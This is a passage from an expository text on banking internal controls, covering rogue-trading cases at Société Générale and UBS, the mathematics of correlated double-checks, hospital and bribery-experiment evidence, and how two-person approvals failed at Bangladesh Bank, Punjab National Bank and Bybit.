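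His main method was to enter invented trades that cancelled the real ones in the bank's systems, and the inspectors counted 947 of them. These trades could not hide a gain or loss once he had closed a real position, so for that he used pairs of invented trades, a purchase and a sale of the same quantity at different prices. On 1 March 2007 he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and selling the same number at €53. This left no position but created a false loss of €22.7 million, which hid a real gain. The inspectors counted 115 transactions of this kind. They also found at least nine false provisions. Staff normally use provisions to adjust a valuation for errors in the model.

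Confirmation should have exposed the invented trades, as it eventually did at Allfirst, but Kerviel understood Société Générale's timetable for confirming trades. The bank confirmed trades with a distant start date only a few days before that date. It did not confirm trades with its subsidiary ClickOptions, and compared the two sets of records once a month. A trade could also sit in the front-office system with its counterparty marked "pending". Kerviel cancelled the invented trades before each check came due and entered new ones. Reviewing cancelled trades would probably have revealed the pattern, but nobody at the bank had that task at the time.

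Margin payments might also have exposed Kerviel, since the futures themselves were real. But the back office made one combined payment to the broker each day for all of the bank's positions, and checked only that the broker's total matched its own, which it did every day. The broker's daily statement also broke down the required deposits by account. One account served only Kerviel's main trading book, which in early November 2007 was responsible for as much as 60 percent of the deposits his division owed the broker in Frankfurt. The middle office never analysed those figures and did not know whose account it was.

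#### The missing manager

Kerviel had no direct supervisor from 12 January to 1 April 2007. His manager had resigned, and the next manager up made no temporary arrangement. The desk's most senior trader signed off most of the monthly results without real control over the desk, and in March Kerviel signed off the results of his own main book. By then his hidden position had reached about €5.5 billion.

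The manager who arrived in April had no experience of running a trading desk. He checked that the desk's net position was within its limit, but the invented trades made it appear so. Société Générale's inspectors believed that he would have uncovered the fraud if he had regularly checked the database of each day's trades. He told them he trusted his traders to answer questions, including those from the control departments. Kerviel's reported earnings rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, and his legitimate work could explain only about €3 million of the €25 million he claimed from trading for the bank's own account. None of his superiors asked for a detailed review, and they accepted his excuses for not taking leave.

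#### Alerts that closed themselves

The inspectors searched for email exchanges in which control staff had raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found 39 directly linked to the fraud, 25 indirectly linked and 10 for which they could establish no link. One invented trade had a maturity date on a Saturday. Another, with a nominal value of €7 billion, had a placeholder instead of a counterparty's name.

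Staff generally followed their procedures, and the inspectors found only three exceptions. When staff asked Kerviel or his assistant about an anomaly, they received an explanation, and the trade was then corrected or cancelled. The procedures did not tell staff to verify the explanation or inform a manager, so they mostly did neither. Kerviel supported his answers with forged emails seven times. He also varied the type of trade, so he had to explain himself to the same people less often.

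In effect, the bank treated an alert as resolved once the two records matched. Kerviel had created the discrepancies, so he could remove them. Cancelling the entry cleared the alert whether the trade was a real booking error or an invention. Finding out why the trade had been entered would have distinguished the two, but nobody was responsible for doing that.

The 39 alerts look more damning in hindsight than they would have at the time, because they were spread over many months and several departments, in a fast-growing business whose middle office was short of staff. The inspectors did not say how many similar alerts honest traders set off, and control staff at a bank where traders often mistype their entries will learn to expect innocent explanations. That is a reasonable excuse for letting a missing broker's name pass, but a much weaker one for a €1.1 billion discrepancy, which the accountants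 attributed to a wrongly entered counterparty without telling their own managers.

The derivatives exchange Eurex also questioned Kerviel's trading, in two letters sent in November 2007. One mentioned that he had bought 6,000 futures, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The compliance department asked Kerviel for an explanation and then sent it to his manager to verify, but the manager did not react.

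#### How the bank found out

At the start of January 2008 Kerviel changed the counterparty on eight invented trades from ClickOptions to an outside firm. The bank then appeared to have an enormous exposure to that firm, and the staff who monitored such risks asked him about it. One of them later admitted that she had not understood his reply. On 9 January he cancelled the trades, the alert disappeared from the daily report, and the staff considered the matter closed.

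The finance department had meanwhile received a copy of the data from before the cancellation, to calculate the bank's regulatory capital requirement. On 15 January the trades produced a far higher requirement than expected. Finance staff could not ignore the cancelled trades, because they had to decide how to treat them in the year-end figures. Kerviel's explanations made no sense to them, so they called him to a meeting and asked for legal documents. He named a different counterparty and forged a confirmation from it. On Saturday 19 January a manager arranged a call to that firm, and the bank learned that the trades were fictitious.

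Again, a call to the supposed counterparty settled the matter. The finance staff had kept asking because they could not finish a calculation without a proper answer. They were not obviously cleverer or more suspicious than the colleagues who had let the trades pass a week earlier.

#### The trading assistant

The case also raises a harder problem for separation, which is that the person doing the checks may know about the fraud. Kerviel's trading assistant belonged to the operations division, which was independent of the front office, and his duties included first-level checks on Kerviel's trading. Yet the inspectors found that he had entered almost 15 percent of the fictitious trades. He also entered seven unusually large provisions, including one of €1.5 billion on 10 January 2008 that hid the previous year's profit. On 31 December 2007 he had emailed Kerviel with the subject line "Valo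 JK + EUR 1,464,129,513". The inspectors calculated the hidden profit on that date as €1,487 million, and thought that nobody could have reached the assistant's figure without knowing about the fictitious trades.

Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (February 2008) found no evidence that anyone had knowingly helped Kerviel. By May the bank's inspectors saw signs of collusion by Kerviel's assistant, but they had not been able to question him and left the matter to the courts. Only Kerviel stood trial. The assistant's ordinary job included entering trades for Kerviel, so the number of false entries does not prove that he knew what they were for, but the email is harder to explain innocently.

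Even if the assistant knew nothing, his post offered little protection. He worked for a division meant to check traders, but spent his days recording one trader's deals and passing on that trader's explanations. When the middle office asked him about a discrepancy in July 2007, he asked Kerviel and repeated the answer unchanged. The colleague who received it had reason to think it came from someone independent of the trading desk.

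#### What Kerviel's superiors knew

Kerviel admitted entering false trades but said his superiors knew about his positions and ignored them while he was making money. The bank denied this, and the inspectors concluded that neither his managers nor his fellow traders knew about his methods or the size of his positions. But they found that his former manager had tolerated smaller unauthorised bets that Kerviel opened and closed within a day. That manager had also informally reprimanded him in 2005 for an unhedged overnight position of about €10 million.

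In 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data into a computer system. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2012. In 2014 France's highest court left the conviction and sentence in place but overturned the damages, because the lower court had not taken the bank's own faults into account. Another appeal court cut the damages to €1 million in 2016.

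The courts therefore rejected his defence but agreed that the bank's poor controls had contributed to the loss. If his superiors had known, the case would be closer to management override than to concealment, and better back-office checks would have helped only if the results also went to someone outside the trading business. The evidence for negligence is much stronger, because his managers had many reasons to investigate and there is no clear proof that they knew what an investigation would find.

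### UBS

Three and a half years later the Swiss bank UBS lost $2.3 billion through Kweku Adoboli, a trader on its London desk for exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds whose shares trade like those of a company. The FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million. Its *Final Notice* (2012) relies mainly on an investigation by an independent firm, and no tribunal tested the findings because UBS settled early. A jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting, and he received a seven-year sentence.

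His methods resembled Kerviel's. He made large, real bets on index futures and hid them with invented trades that appeared to offset them. UBS's system let him record a futures trade with a counterparty called "internal", without naming another desk or recording that desk's side of the trade. He also recorded real trades late and invented fund trades with distant settlement dates.

UBS's operations division, which handled confirmations and reconciliations, found some internal futures trades with no counterparty. One showed up in its daily reconciliation from mid-July until August 2011. A junior employee accepted Adoboli's explanation, and after Adoboli reversed the position, operations cleared the item without investigating further. The finance staff responsible for verifying the desk's profits therefore never heard about it.

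The FSA found that staff who supported the desk saw the main role of operations as facilitation. They helped traders clear breaks, the bank's term for records that did not match, relying on what the traders told them. The reports that operations produced for managers were mostly designed to improve efficiency, rather than to show whether one trader was behind an unusual number of breaks. If a department is judged on how quickly it clears breaks, its staff have a reason to accept a trader's quick explanation rather than ask to see the contract.

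Two other influences may have weakened the staff's independence. Some people in the middle office hoped to become traders, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the front office. The independent firm did not examine particular individuals on this point, so it remains a plausible suspicion. Junior staff had also come to expect a lot of breaks from this desk, so they investigated them less. That approach is sensible when a desk is merely careless, but it can let a dishonest trader's fraud go undetected.

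Supervision had gaps as well. In April 2011 the desk moved to another part of the bank, under a supervisor in the United States. The report on cancelled, amended and late fund trades kept going to the previous supervisor. The equivalent report on futures did not work until 26 August, and after that it went only to the desk's own traders. During August Adoboli asked the finance division to leave a total of $1.6 billion in profits and losses out of the desk's results temporarily, supposedly because of booking errors and delays, and a junior employee did not properly challenge him.

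Senior people could also miss a problem that was escalated to them. The July accounts showed an unexplained difference of 209 million Swiss francs from the desk. In late August, a risk committee in the finance division discussed it and concluded that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the difference on 31 August. Two weeks later, after an accountant had kept questioning him about his trades, he confessed in an email.

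The case is especially discouraging because UBS had studied Société Générale's losses. In July 2008 it reviewed its own exposure to rogue trading and noted that its control staff were not challenging traders enough. It also suggested a closer look at controls in the exchange-traded funds business. In a December 2010 follow-up, the bank concluded that communication and training had dealt with the first problem, and that the exchange-traded funds controls needed no special review because a recent audit had covered the desk. Adoboli had been hiding unauthorised trades since December 2008. Telling junior employees to challenge traders evidently did little while their managers still wanted breaks cleared quickly.

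### Macquarie's London metals desk

The same weakness appeared more recently, on a smaller scale, at the London branch of the Australian bank Macquarie. Between June 2020 and February 2022, a trader on its metals desk recorded more than 400 fictitious trades to hide his losses, and reversing them cost the bank about $58 million. Prompt confirmation with the other side should have exposed these trades too, because they had no real counterparty. In November 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the FSA's successors, fined the branch about £13 million. According to the regulator, the bank already knew about some of the weaknesses that let the trades go undetected but had been too slow to fix them.

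### What makes separation effective

Changing reporting lines would have helped most at Allfirst, where the person responsible for trading profits also had the final say over the controls. It would have helped less at Société Générale and UBS, where operations already belonged to a separate division. The operations staff at both banks lacked outside evidence and had no reason to insist on it.

Requiring staff to resolve every alert is not enough unless the rule defines what counts as resolving one. Société Générale's staff did resolve their alerts, by the standard they had been given. A workable standard is that someone has established why the anomaly arose, using evidence the trader did not supply. That is too much work for every typing error, so a bank would need to reserve it for large amounts, repeated problems from the same trader, and trades that disappear as soon as someone asks about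 them.

| What separation needs | What happened without it | How a bank can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reporting lines | Allfirst's treasurer was responsible for both trading profits and the controls on trading. | Find the first manager whom the trader and the checker have in common, and see whether that person's success depends on the trader's profits. |
| Confirmation with outside parties | Allfirst skipped it for some Asian trades. Société Générale left enough time for Kerviel to cancel false trades first. | Sample recent trades, including cancelled ones, and contact the other party using details that did not come from the trader. |
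| Staff able to question a trader | UBS's operations staff saw their job as helping traders clear breaks. Rusnak bullied Allfirst's back office. | Look for recent cases in which a junior employee rejected a trader's explanation and managers supported the employee. |
| Someone who must resolve each alert | Two Allfirst departments each left a broken limit to the other. Société Générale closed alerts when the trade disappeared. | Check that each closed alert has a named owner, a cause and evidence from someone other than the trader. |

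## Dual control and the four-eyes principle

Segregation of duties divides the steps of a transaction among people who usually act alone, whereas dual control requires two people for a single step. A bank can have either without the other. If a trader can buy futures alone while the back office confirms and records the purchase, the bank has segregation without dual control. If two traders must approve every large order but also keep the books, it has dual control without segregation, and the two can hide trades if they collude.

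People in banking use these terms loosely. Strictly, the four-eyes principle means that one person reviews and approves what another has decided or prepared. But *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) quotes 1997 international guidelines for bank supervisors that use the phrase for segregation of functions, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures, which do not all protect against the same thing.

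### Joint custody, sequential approval and quorums

Under joint custody, two people each hold one key to a vault or half of its combination, so neither can steal from it without the other present. This works only if both stay until the door is shut and neither learns the other's half of the combination. Joint custody is much less effective against mistakes, because the second key-holder may be unable to tell whether a colleague is taking out the right amount of cash.

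In sequential approval, one person prepares an action and another releases it. The software version is called maker-checker, and the wire room uses it for payment orders. The checker has a specific payment to examine and so can stop both theft and error, but only by comparing the payment with the customer's instruction.

Quorum approval allows any k people from a group of n to authorise an action, for example any two of five managers. Its main advantage is that work can continue when someone is away. If a vault needs two particular key-holders and one falls ill, nobody can open it, whereas any two of five managers could open it with the other three absent. The drawback is that ten different pairs could collude instead of one.

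A quorum also lets the person making a request choose whom to ask. Suppose one of the five managers wants approval for a bad payment, and each of the other four has a 10 percent chance of approving it. If the manager can ask them one after another, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. A rule that any refusal blocks the request stops the manager from asking until someone agrees, but it lets one stubborn colleague hold up proper payments. AI developers face the same trade-off when they set a quorum for access to model weights.

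| Form | Against one dishonest employee | Against an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Joint custody | Strong, while both people are present | Weak, unless both also count or check what they handle |
| Sequential approval | Depends on whether the approver examines the item | Good, if the approver works from the original instruction |
| Quorum approval | Needs k willing people, but the requester may pick the most lenient | Depends on what the k approvers look at; the others add no check |

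Collusion and stolen credentials can defeat all three.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose two people at a bank check each payment, and each misses a bad one with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². With p = 0.1, that is 1 percent, so the second checker would cut undetected errors to a tenth.

In practice, people tend to miss the same things. The correlation between their misses, r, is 0 if one person's miss tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 if they miss exactly the same items. The general formula is:

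P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1−p)

If each miss scores 1 and each catch scores 0, the probability that both people miss is the average of the product of their two scores. That equals the product of their average scores, p², plus their covariance, which is r times the variance of a single score, p(1−p).

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the result is 0.01 + 0.027, or 3.7 percent. Out of 1,000 bad payments, one checker would miss 100, two independent checkers would miss 10, and these two would miss 37. The second checker misses 10 percent of all bad payments, but 37 percent of those the first checker missed.

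More accurate checkers don't solve the problem, because the second person still misses at least a share r of what the first person misses. Dividing the formula by p gives this share as p + r(1−p). With r = 0.3, the second person catches at most 70 percent of the first person's misses, however small p is. If p falls to 0.01, both miss about 0.31 percent of bad payments, about 31 times the figure for independent checkers.

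Adding a third checker may not help much either, depending on why the checkers miss the same payments. In one simple model, something affects all the checkers equally 30 percent of the time, so that they all miss the payment or all catch it, and otherwise they work independently. The correlation between any two checkers is then 0.3. All three would miss 3.07 percent of bad payments, only slightly less than the 3.7 percent for two, whereas three independent checkers would miss 0.1 percent.

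Several ordinary working conditions raise r. If two people look at the same misleading screen, it will mislead them both. A junior employee may defer to a senior colleague's judgement. Both people will be rushed if the whole team has the same deadline. Each may also trust that the other has checked, so neither properly checks the items that look routine.

That kind of trust also makes each person less careful, which raises p. Suppose a lone checker would miss 10 percent of bad payments, but two checkers each relax and miss 20 percent, with a correlation of 0.4. Together they miss 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16, or 10.4 percent, so the bank pays for two people and gets slightly less protection than it had with one.

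The formula applies to honest checkers looking for someone else's mistake. If one of the two checkers is the thief, that person will certainly approve the payment, so the bank depends entirely on the other. The thief can also choose the time and type of payment that the other checker is least likely to examine.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020 it meant to pass on about $7.8 million of interest to the lenders, but sent them roughly $900 million, mostly its own money. According to the appeal ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the loan was not due for another three years.

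Three people had approved the payment. A contractor's employee entered it, a colleague at the contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. The software could make the intended interest payment only by treating the whole loan as repaid, so the staff had to divert the principal to an internal account. That required changing three settings, but all three people believed that changing one was enough.

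The software warned them that money was about to leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning matched what they expected to see.

For this payment, three approvals gave little more protection than one, because all three approvers held the same false belief about the software. A fourth with the same training would probably have approved it too. The bank needed a check that worked even if everyone misunderstood the settings, such as a display of the total about to be sent, which someone could compare with the intended $7.8 million.

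Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. A trial judge ruled for them, finding that they had believed in good faith that Revlon was repaying its loan early. An appeal court reversed the decision in September 2022, and that December Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). A check that caught the mistake before the payment would have prevented more than two years of litigation.

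### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent, credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) made the error public the following February. A payments employee missed it, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it at the start of the next business day. The employee had been using a rarely needed backup screen whose amount field was prefilled with zeros that the user had to delete.

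A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted it, and the bank reversed it several hours later. The employee, who was not acting as an approver, had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, which an extra $81 trillion would distort however the payment had looked on the entry screen. The check worked because it used different evidence, as reconciliation does.

The transfer was internal and no money left the bank. Citigroup said there was no impact on itself or the client (Fortune, 2025). The bank told regulators that the error was a "near miss", which Quartz defines as a case where a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. Quartz reports ten such incidents. An external wire transfer of even a small fraction of that amount could have been final long before anyone checked the balances.

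These two cases show how a second approval can fail, but not how often. When an approver spots a mistake and sends the payment back, the catch doesn't appear in news reports or court records. To estimate r, a bank would need to know how many of the first person's mistakes the second person catches. Few banks publish such data, so the best direct observations of double-checking come from hospitals.

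### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Many children's hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined whether this reduces errors, using observers who watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients.

The nurses nearly always double-checked when the rules required it, but rarely did so independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning that the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced what the second nurse looked for. For example, a nurse who announces the dose while handing over the syringe has told her colleague what to find. Westbrook and colleagues found that primed double-checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single nurse checking alone. Each double-check took an average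 of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

According to a later review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, more than 90 percent of the nurses' checks complied with the rules but only about 1 percent were fully independent. One percent of all the doses observed would be only about fifty, so the study provides little evidence about how well an independent second check works. It does show that the nurses usually followed a rule requiring two people but rarely checked independently.

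Westbrook and colleagues also found that when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to, they made fewer and less serious errors. One explanation is that a nurse who asks for a second opinion has a real doubt and wants an answer. Another is that careful nurses ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes. The observers did not assign the checks at random, so the data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

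Other hospital evidence is mixed. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only thirteen studies, including two randomised trials and one randomised simulation. It concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checking is associated with lower error rates than single-checking. Most of the studies comparing the two had not established whether the checks were independent. However, *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double-checking to a 30 percent lower risk of a patient missing a dose.

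A second person may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff looked for deliberate errors, the median participant completed one of the seven items on the double-check list. About half checked the dosage, and fewer than 30 percent completed any of the other items.

These findings carry over fairly well to mistakes in payments. A bank employee releasing a wire, like a nurse confirming a dose, often checks a colleague's finished work under time pressure and usually finds nothing wrong. The review of nurses' checking recommends that the second nurse work from the original order without seeing the first nurse's verification until the end. A second bank employee could likewise type the amount and account number from the customer's instruction without seeing the first employee's entry, and the system would release the payment only if the two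 entries matched.

Having a second employee retype the payment details would catch an extra zero, a wrong digit or an account number altered by a thief. It would not catch a forged instruction, because both employees would copy the same false details. Hospital studies of double-checking are weaker evidence about theft in general, since the nurses were not trying to hide a wrong dose from a colleague.

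### When the first person expects a correction

So far, we have assumed that the first person does the same work whether or not someone else will review it. Brown and colleagues tested that assumption with 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks gave to 3,661 small businesses between 2006 and 2013. More than three-quarters of the ratings needed approval from a second person, a credit officer.

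All six banks used the same rating model. It combined a score from a company's accounts and repayment history with the loan officer's answers to seven questions on topics such as management quality. The ratings ran from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest). For companies with the strongest accounts, only the loan officer's answers could change the rating. A loan officer could also override the result and propose another rating, with a written reason. If the rating needed approval, the credit officer then accepted or corrected it.

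The banks rewarded loan officers, directly or indirectly, for the volume of their lending, so loan officers gained from a favourable rating. Credit officers received no reward for volume, and their performance reviews took account of loan quality.

Brown and colleagues found that loan officers proposed significantly higher ratings when a credit officer had to approve them. Credit officers expected this and reversed part of the increase. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that were hardest to observe, because credit officers were least likely to correct those. Overall, the approval step did not make the credit assessments more informative.

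Review depended on the loan officer's rank and on how much the client owed the bank, so loan officers could predict it and adjust. For the same reason, the reviewed ratings were not a random sample, and larger loans may differ from smaller ones in ways that affect the ratings. Three of the banks sent over 90 percent of ratings for approval and two sent almost none, so the comparison is partly between banks.

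This evidence comes from banks but concerns matters of judgement. A loan officer can call a company's managers "above average" and let the credit officer discount the claim. A clerk entering a $2 million wire has no reason to overstate the amount and rely on a colleague to reduce it. The closest parallel on a trading desk is the valuation of a position with no market price, where a trader who expects the middle office to mark it down has a reason to start high.

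Where loan officers have less discretion, a second check may work better. Brown and colleagues cite Berg (2014), who found that internal risk management reduced credit risk in mortgage lending. They suggest that review is probably a poor substitute for paying loan officers according to the quality of their loans, because officers will find ways around the review.

### When both people can gain

A second approver might also be tempted to join in the misconduct. Economists have studied this with bribery games, in which volunteers play officials and people who may bribe them. Schikora ran one with 192 participants at the University of Munich (*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, 2011).

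In the basic version, one player could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, accept it and deliver a favour, or accept it and do nothing. If the bribe was 5 and the official delivered the favour, the official received 15 and paid 4, while the briber spent 5 and received 16. Each ended up 11 units better off, but the public lost 24. In some sessions the loss fell on other participants, and in others it reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders.

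To introduce the four-eyes principle, Schikora replaced the single official with two who had to agree. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute before making a final decision. The corrupt deal failed without agreement, so either official could stop it by continuing to refuse.

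With one official, 25 percent of possible deals ended in a bribe and a favour. If two such officials had decided independently, the figure would have been about 6 percent. The actual figure with two officials was 47 percent when each received the full bribe and 42 percent when they split it.

Discussion seems to have been a large part of the reason. When the two officials initially disagreed about delivering the favour, the one who objected could have vetoed it, but the deal still went through in 73 percent of cases with full bribes and 53 percent with split ones. Of the 132 statements Schikora classified from the messages, 56 percent argued for a strategy to earn more from the bribes. Only about 12 percent mentioned the harm to others, and the partner usually followed with an argument about money.

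This result is weaker evidence against dual control than it seems, because Schikora counted a deal as failed whether the official refused the bribe or took it and delivered nothing. Single officials and pairs did not differ significantly in how they responded to the bribe itself. They differed at the later stage, where pairs were better at keeping a profitable arrangement going over ten rounds with the same briber. Pairs delivered more often after large bribes and less often after small ones. Adding a second official therefore mainly made corrupt officials more reliable, which is bad for the public but different from corrupting honest ones.

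Similar experiments support the view that communication matters. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) found more corruption among groups than individuals in China and Germany, both when offering bribes and when taking them. Group members could talk to each other in that experiment too. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch instead required two potential bribers to agree without communicating. The second person made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

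Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, compared officials who could communicate with officials who could not. In this student project at the University of Passau, 177 people played in groups of one firm and two officials. A bribe succeeded only if both officials accepted it, and in half of the conditions they could first chat for 30 seconds.

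Chatting barely changed how often an individual official accepted a bribe (50 percent without it, 52 percent with it), but it raised the share of bribes that both officials accepted from 25 to 41 percent. Putting these figures into the formula for correlated misses, with acceptance in place of a miss, gives a correlation of 0 without the chat and about 0.6 with it. Half a minute of conversation apparently made the two decisions less independent, though the exact size of the effect deserves little weight because the participants played for snacks and drinks rather than money.

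Bribery games resemble banking only where both people stand to gain. In a payments team, an employee asked to release a transfer to a colleague's friend normally gets nothing for it and risks dismissal or prosecution. The players in Munich faced no punishment and earned about €14 on average. Two traders who share a bonus pool are much more like those players, so neither should approve the other's limit breaches.

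The games also suggest changing how approval works. Schikora's reluctant officials had to refuse up to three times, the last time after hearing their partner's arguments. A bank can get and record the approver's decision before the two people discuss the payment, and send any refusal to someone outside the team. The approver can still ask questions, but the person who wants the payment can no longer talk the approver out of a refusal without anyone else knowing.

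## How approvals by two people have been defeated

An approval rule can be defeated without a careless or dishonest approver. At Bangladesh Bank, intruders used staff logins. At Punjab National Bank, employees sent guarantees that never appeared in the bank's books. At the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, attackers changed what the approvers saw on their screens. At a small bank in Kansas, staff approved ruinous payments because their chief executive asked them to.

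### Bangladesh Bank: stolen logins

Bangladesh Bank, the central bank of Bangladesh, keeps dollar reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sends payment orders through Swift, a network banks use to exchange payment instructions. In February 2016, hackers used stolen credentials to send about three dozen orders totaling nearly $1 billion (Fortune, 2016). About $101 million left the account. A Sri Lankan bank returned $20 million because the payment looked irregular. In a lawsuit over the rest, Bangladesh Bank (2019) put its loss at $81,001,662.12.

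Eight officials at Bangladesh Bank could transfer money through Swift, according to Prothom Alo's *BB reserve heist*. Creating, approving and submitting a message are separate powers, so a bank can give them to different people. This helps only if nobody else uses those people's logins. In a notice to customers about the Bangladesh Bank theft and a similar one, Swift said that the attackers had obtained valid credentials with all three powers and had impersonated the operators. The attackers could therefore perform every step, no matter how Bangladesh Bank had divided the steps among its eight officials.

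The New York Fed relied on the same evidence, so it was not an independent further approver. One of its officials told reporters that each central bank with an account there had agreed that it could use Swift's protocols to verify requests (The Daily Star). Fortune (2016) reported that Richard Dzina, a New York Fed executive, said its staff had "acted properly" because the hackers had valid credentials. The staff probably did follow the procedure, but a procedure that checks only credentials can't detect a thief who has them.

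The New York Fed queried some of the payments, but its questions went to the system the intruders had broken into. According to an FBI affidavit published by the US Department of Justice, the hackers used malware to interfere with both the printed confirmations and the database of sent messages at the banks they robbed. Staff in Dhaka found the printer out of order on a Friday, the first day of their weekend, and put off the repair. NDTV reported that they regained access on Monday 8 February and printed three questions from New York about suspicious transactions. By the next day, nearly all the money had left the Philippine accounts that received it. A phone call to an official at home would have been much more likely to reach someone in time.

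The first remedy was a new protocol that required the New York Fed to phone one of two or three named officials, whose voice samples it held, before clearing any request from Bangladesh Bank. By August 2016 the bank was already discussing a return to Swift messages alone, though a senior official there wanted more time to improve the system first.

Swift started a security programme for its customers in 2016, and its mandatory controls now cover separating privileges and detecting unusual transactions. Institutions must also have their compliance independently assessed each year, according to Open Security Architecture's *SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework v2024*. About a decade after the theft, Bangladesh Bank was adding software that automatically suspends suspect transfers (Bonik Barta, *Bangladesh Bank moves to tighten SWIFT security with AML tools*), which gives staff time to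 check them by phone.

### Punjab National Bank: messages outside the ledger

In early 2018, Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned Indian bank, discovered a fraud at a Mumbai branch. The Reserve Bank of India's statement on the fraud (2018) put it at $1.77 billion. The following month, India's Ministry of Finance (2018) told Parliament that the bank had issued fraudulent guarantees worth 129.68 billion rupees (roughly $2 billion) since March 2011.

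The guarantees were letters of undertaking, in which Punjab National Bank promised to pay so that a customer could borrow from another Indian bank's foreign branch. An authorized official was supposed to approve each letter, with legal documents to support it. According to Business Standard, the fraudulent letters went out over Swift without that approval, and nobody entered them in the core banking system, the software that holds the bank's ledger. The foreign branches lent the money because they had received authentic messages from a bank they trusted.

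Investigators accuse a deputy manager of sending the letters without recording them. NDTV reports that one official also gave his Swift password to employees of Nirav Modi, the jeweller whose companies borrowed much of the money. If so, the bank could not be sure that its own staff were sending the messages. The bank alleged in its criminal complaint that Modi, his uncle and others had colluded with its officials.

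The bank's Swift terminal was not linked to its ledger, so it would send a guarantee whether or not the ledger contained one. The bank had assumed that every Swift message had an approved transaction behind it. An unrecorded guarantee is harder to detect than a false payment, which reduces a cash balance that someone should notice at the next reconciliation. A guarantee costs the issuing bank nothing until the borrower fails to repay, so the balances still look correct. To find the missing entry, someone would have had to compare the outgoing messages with the ledger.

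The Reserve Bank of India had warned banks about their Swift controls in August and November 2016. According to Business Standard, it later told the finance ministry that Punjab National Bank had assured it the bank was carrying out the instructions. But the regulator had not compelled state banks to link the two systems. "This has been going on for six years and nobody pointed it out," one of its senior officials said of the auditors and inspectors, in a Reuters report that Firstpost carried.

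Afterwards Punjab National Bank sent its Swift messages through three layers of approval, including a maker and a checker, and promised to connect Swift to its ledger. The state-owned banks agreed to make the same connection by 30 April 2018, as Eastern Mirror (2018) reported. The connection matters more than the extra layers, because an official who has collected three passwords can pass all three. If a guarantee can't be sent unless it is in the ledger, he also has to create a false entry where accountants and auditors can find it. The government also told banks to rotate staff, since an official who stays in one post for years can keep such a scheme going.

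### Bybit: a false display

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a cold wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft in history, according to Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025). A cold wallet stores cryptocurrency apart from an exchange's everyday systems. Bybit required a quorum of at least three people to sign each transaction from the wallet, according to NCC Group.

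The signers approved a change that gave the attackers control of Bybit's cold wallet, thinking it was a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets. Forensic investigators soon found that the attackers had taken over a computer belonging to a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software, and had added code aimed at Bybit's signers, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports that Safe reached the same conclusion and that the hack had not compromised Bybit's own infrastructure. On the day of the theft, the security firm Trail of Bits had suspected that the attackers had broken into the signers' own devices.

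At Bybit, unlike at Bangladesh Bank, the real signers used their own credentials, but their screens did not show the transaction they were signing. When all the signers rely on the same false display, the correlation between their misses is 1, so three signers, or even ten, are no more likely than one to catch a bad transaction.

Displaying the total might have been enough at Citibank, where the software was misleading by accident, but an attacker who controls the screen can falsify the total. The second view therefore has to come from equipment the attacker has not compromised. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends using a separate, secure workstation to work out independently what the transaction contains, and having the signers compare the result, character by character, with what their signing devices show. This would probably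 have exposed the change. However, comparing long strings is tedious, and people who do it for every routine transfer may start to skim. A plain warning on a second device, such as "this changes who controls the wallet", would be harder to overlook.

After the theft, Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and resumed service in phases, according to Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*. The rebuild makes a repeat by the same route less likely, but it does not help signers who still have only one display to check what they are approving.

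### Management override at Heartland Tri-State Bank

A separate approver can see exactly what is happening and still approve it because the request comes from someone they feel unable to refuse. This form of management override leaves two names in the log, so the control appears to have worked.

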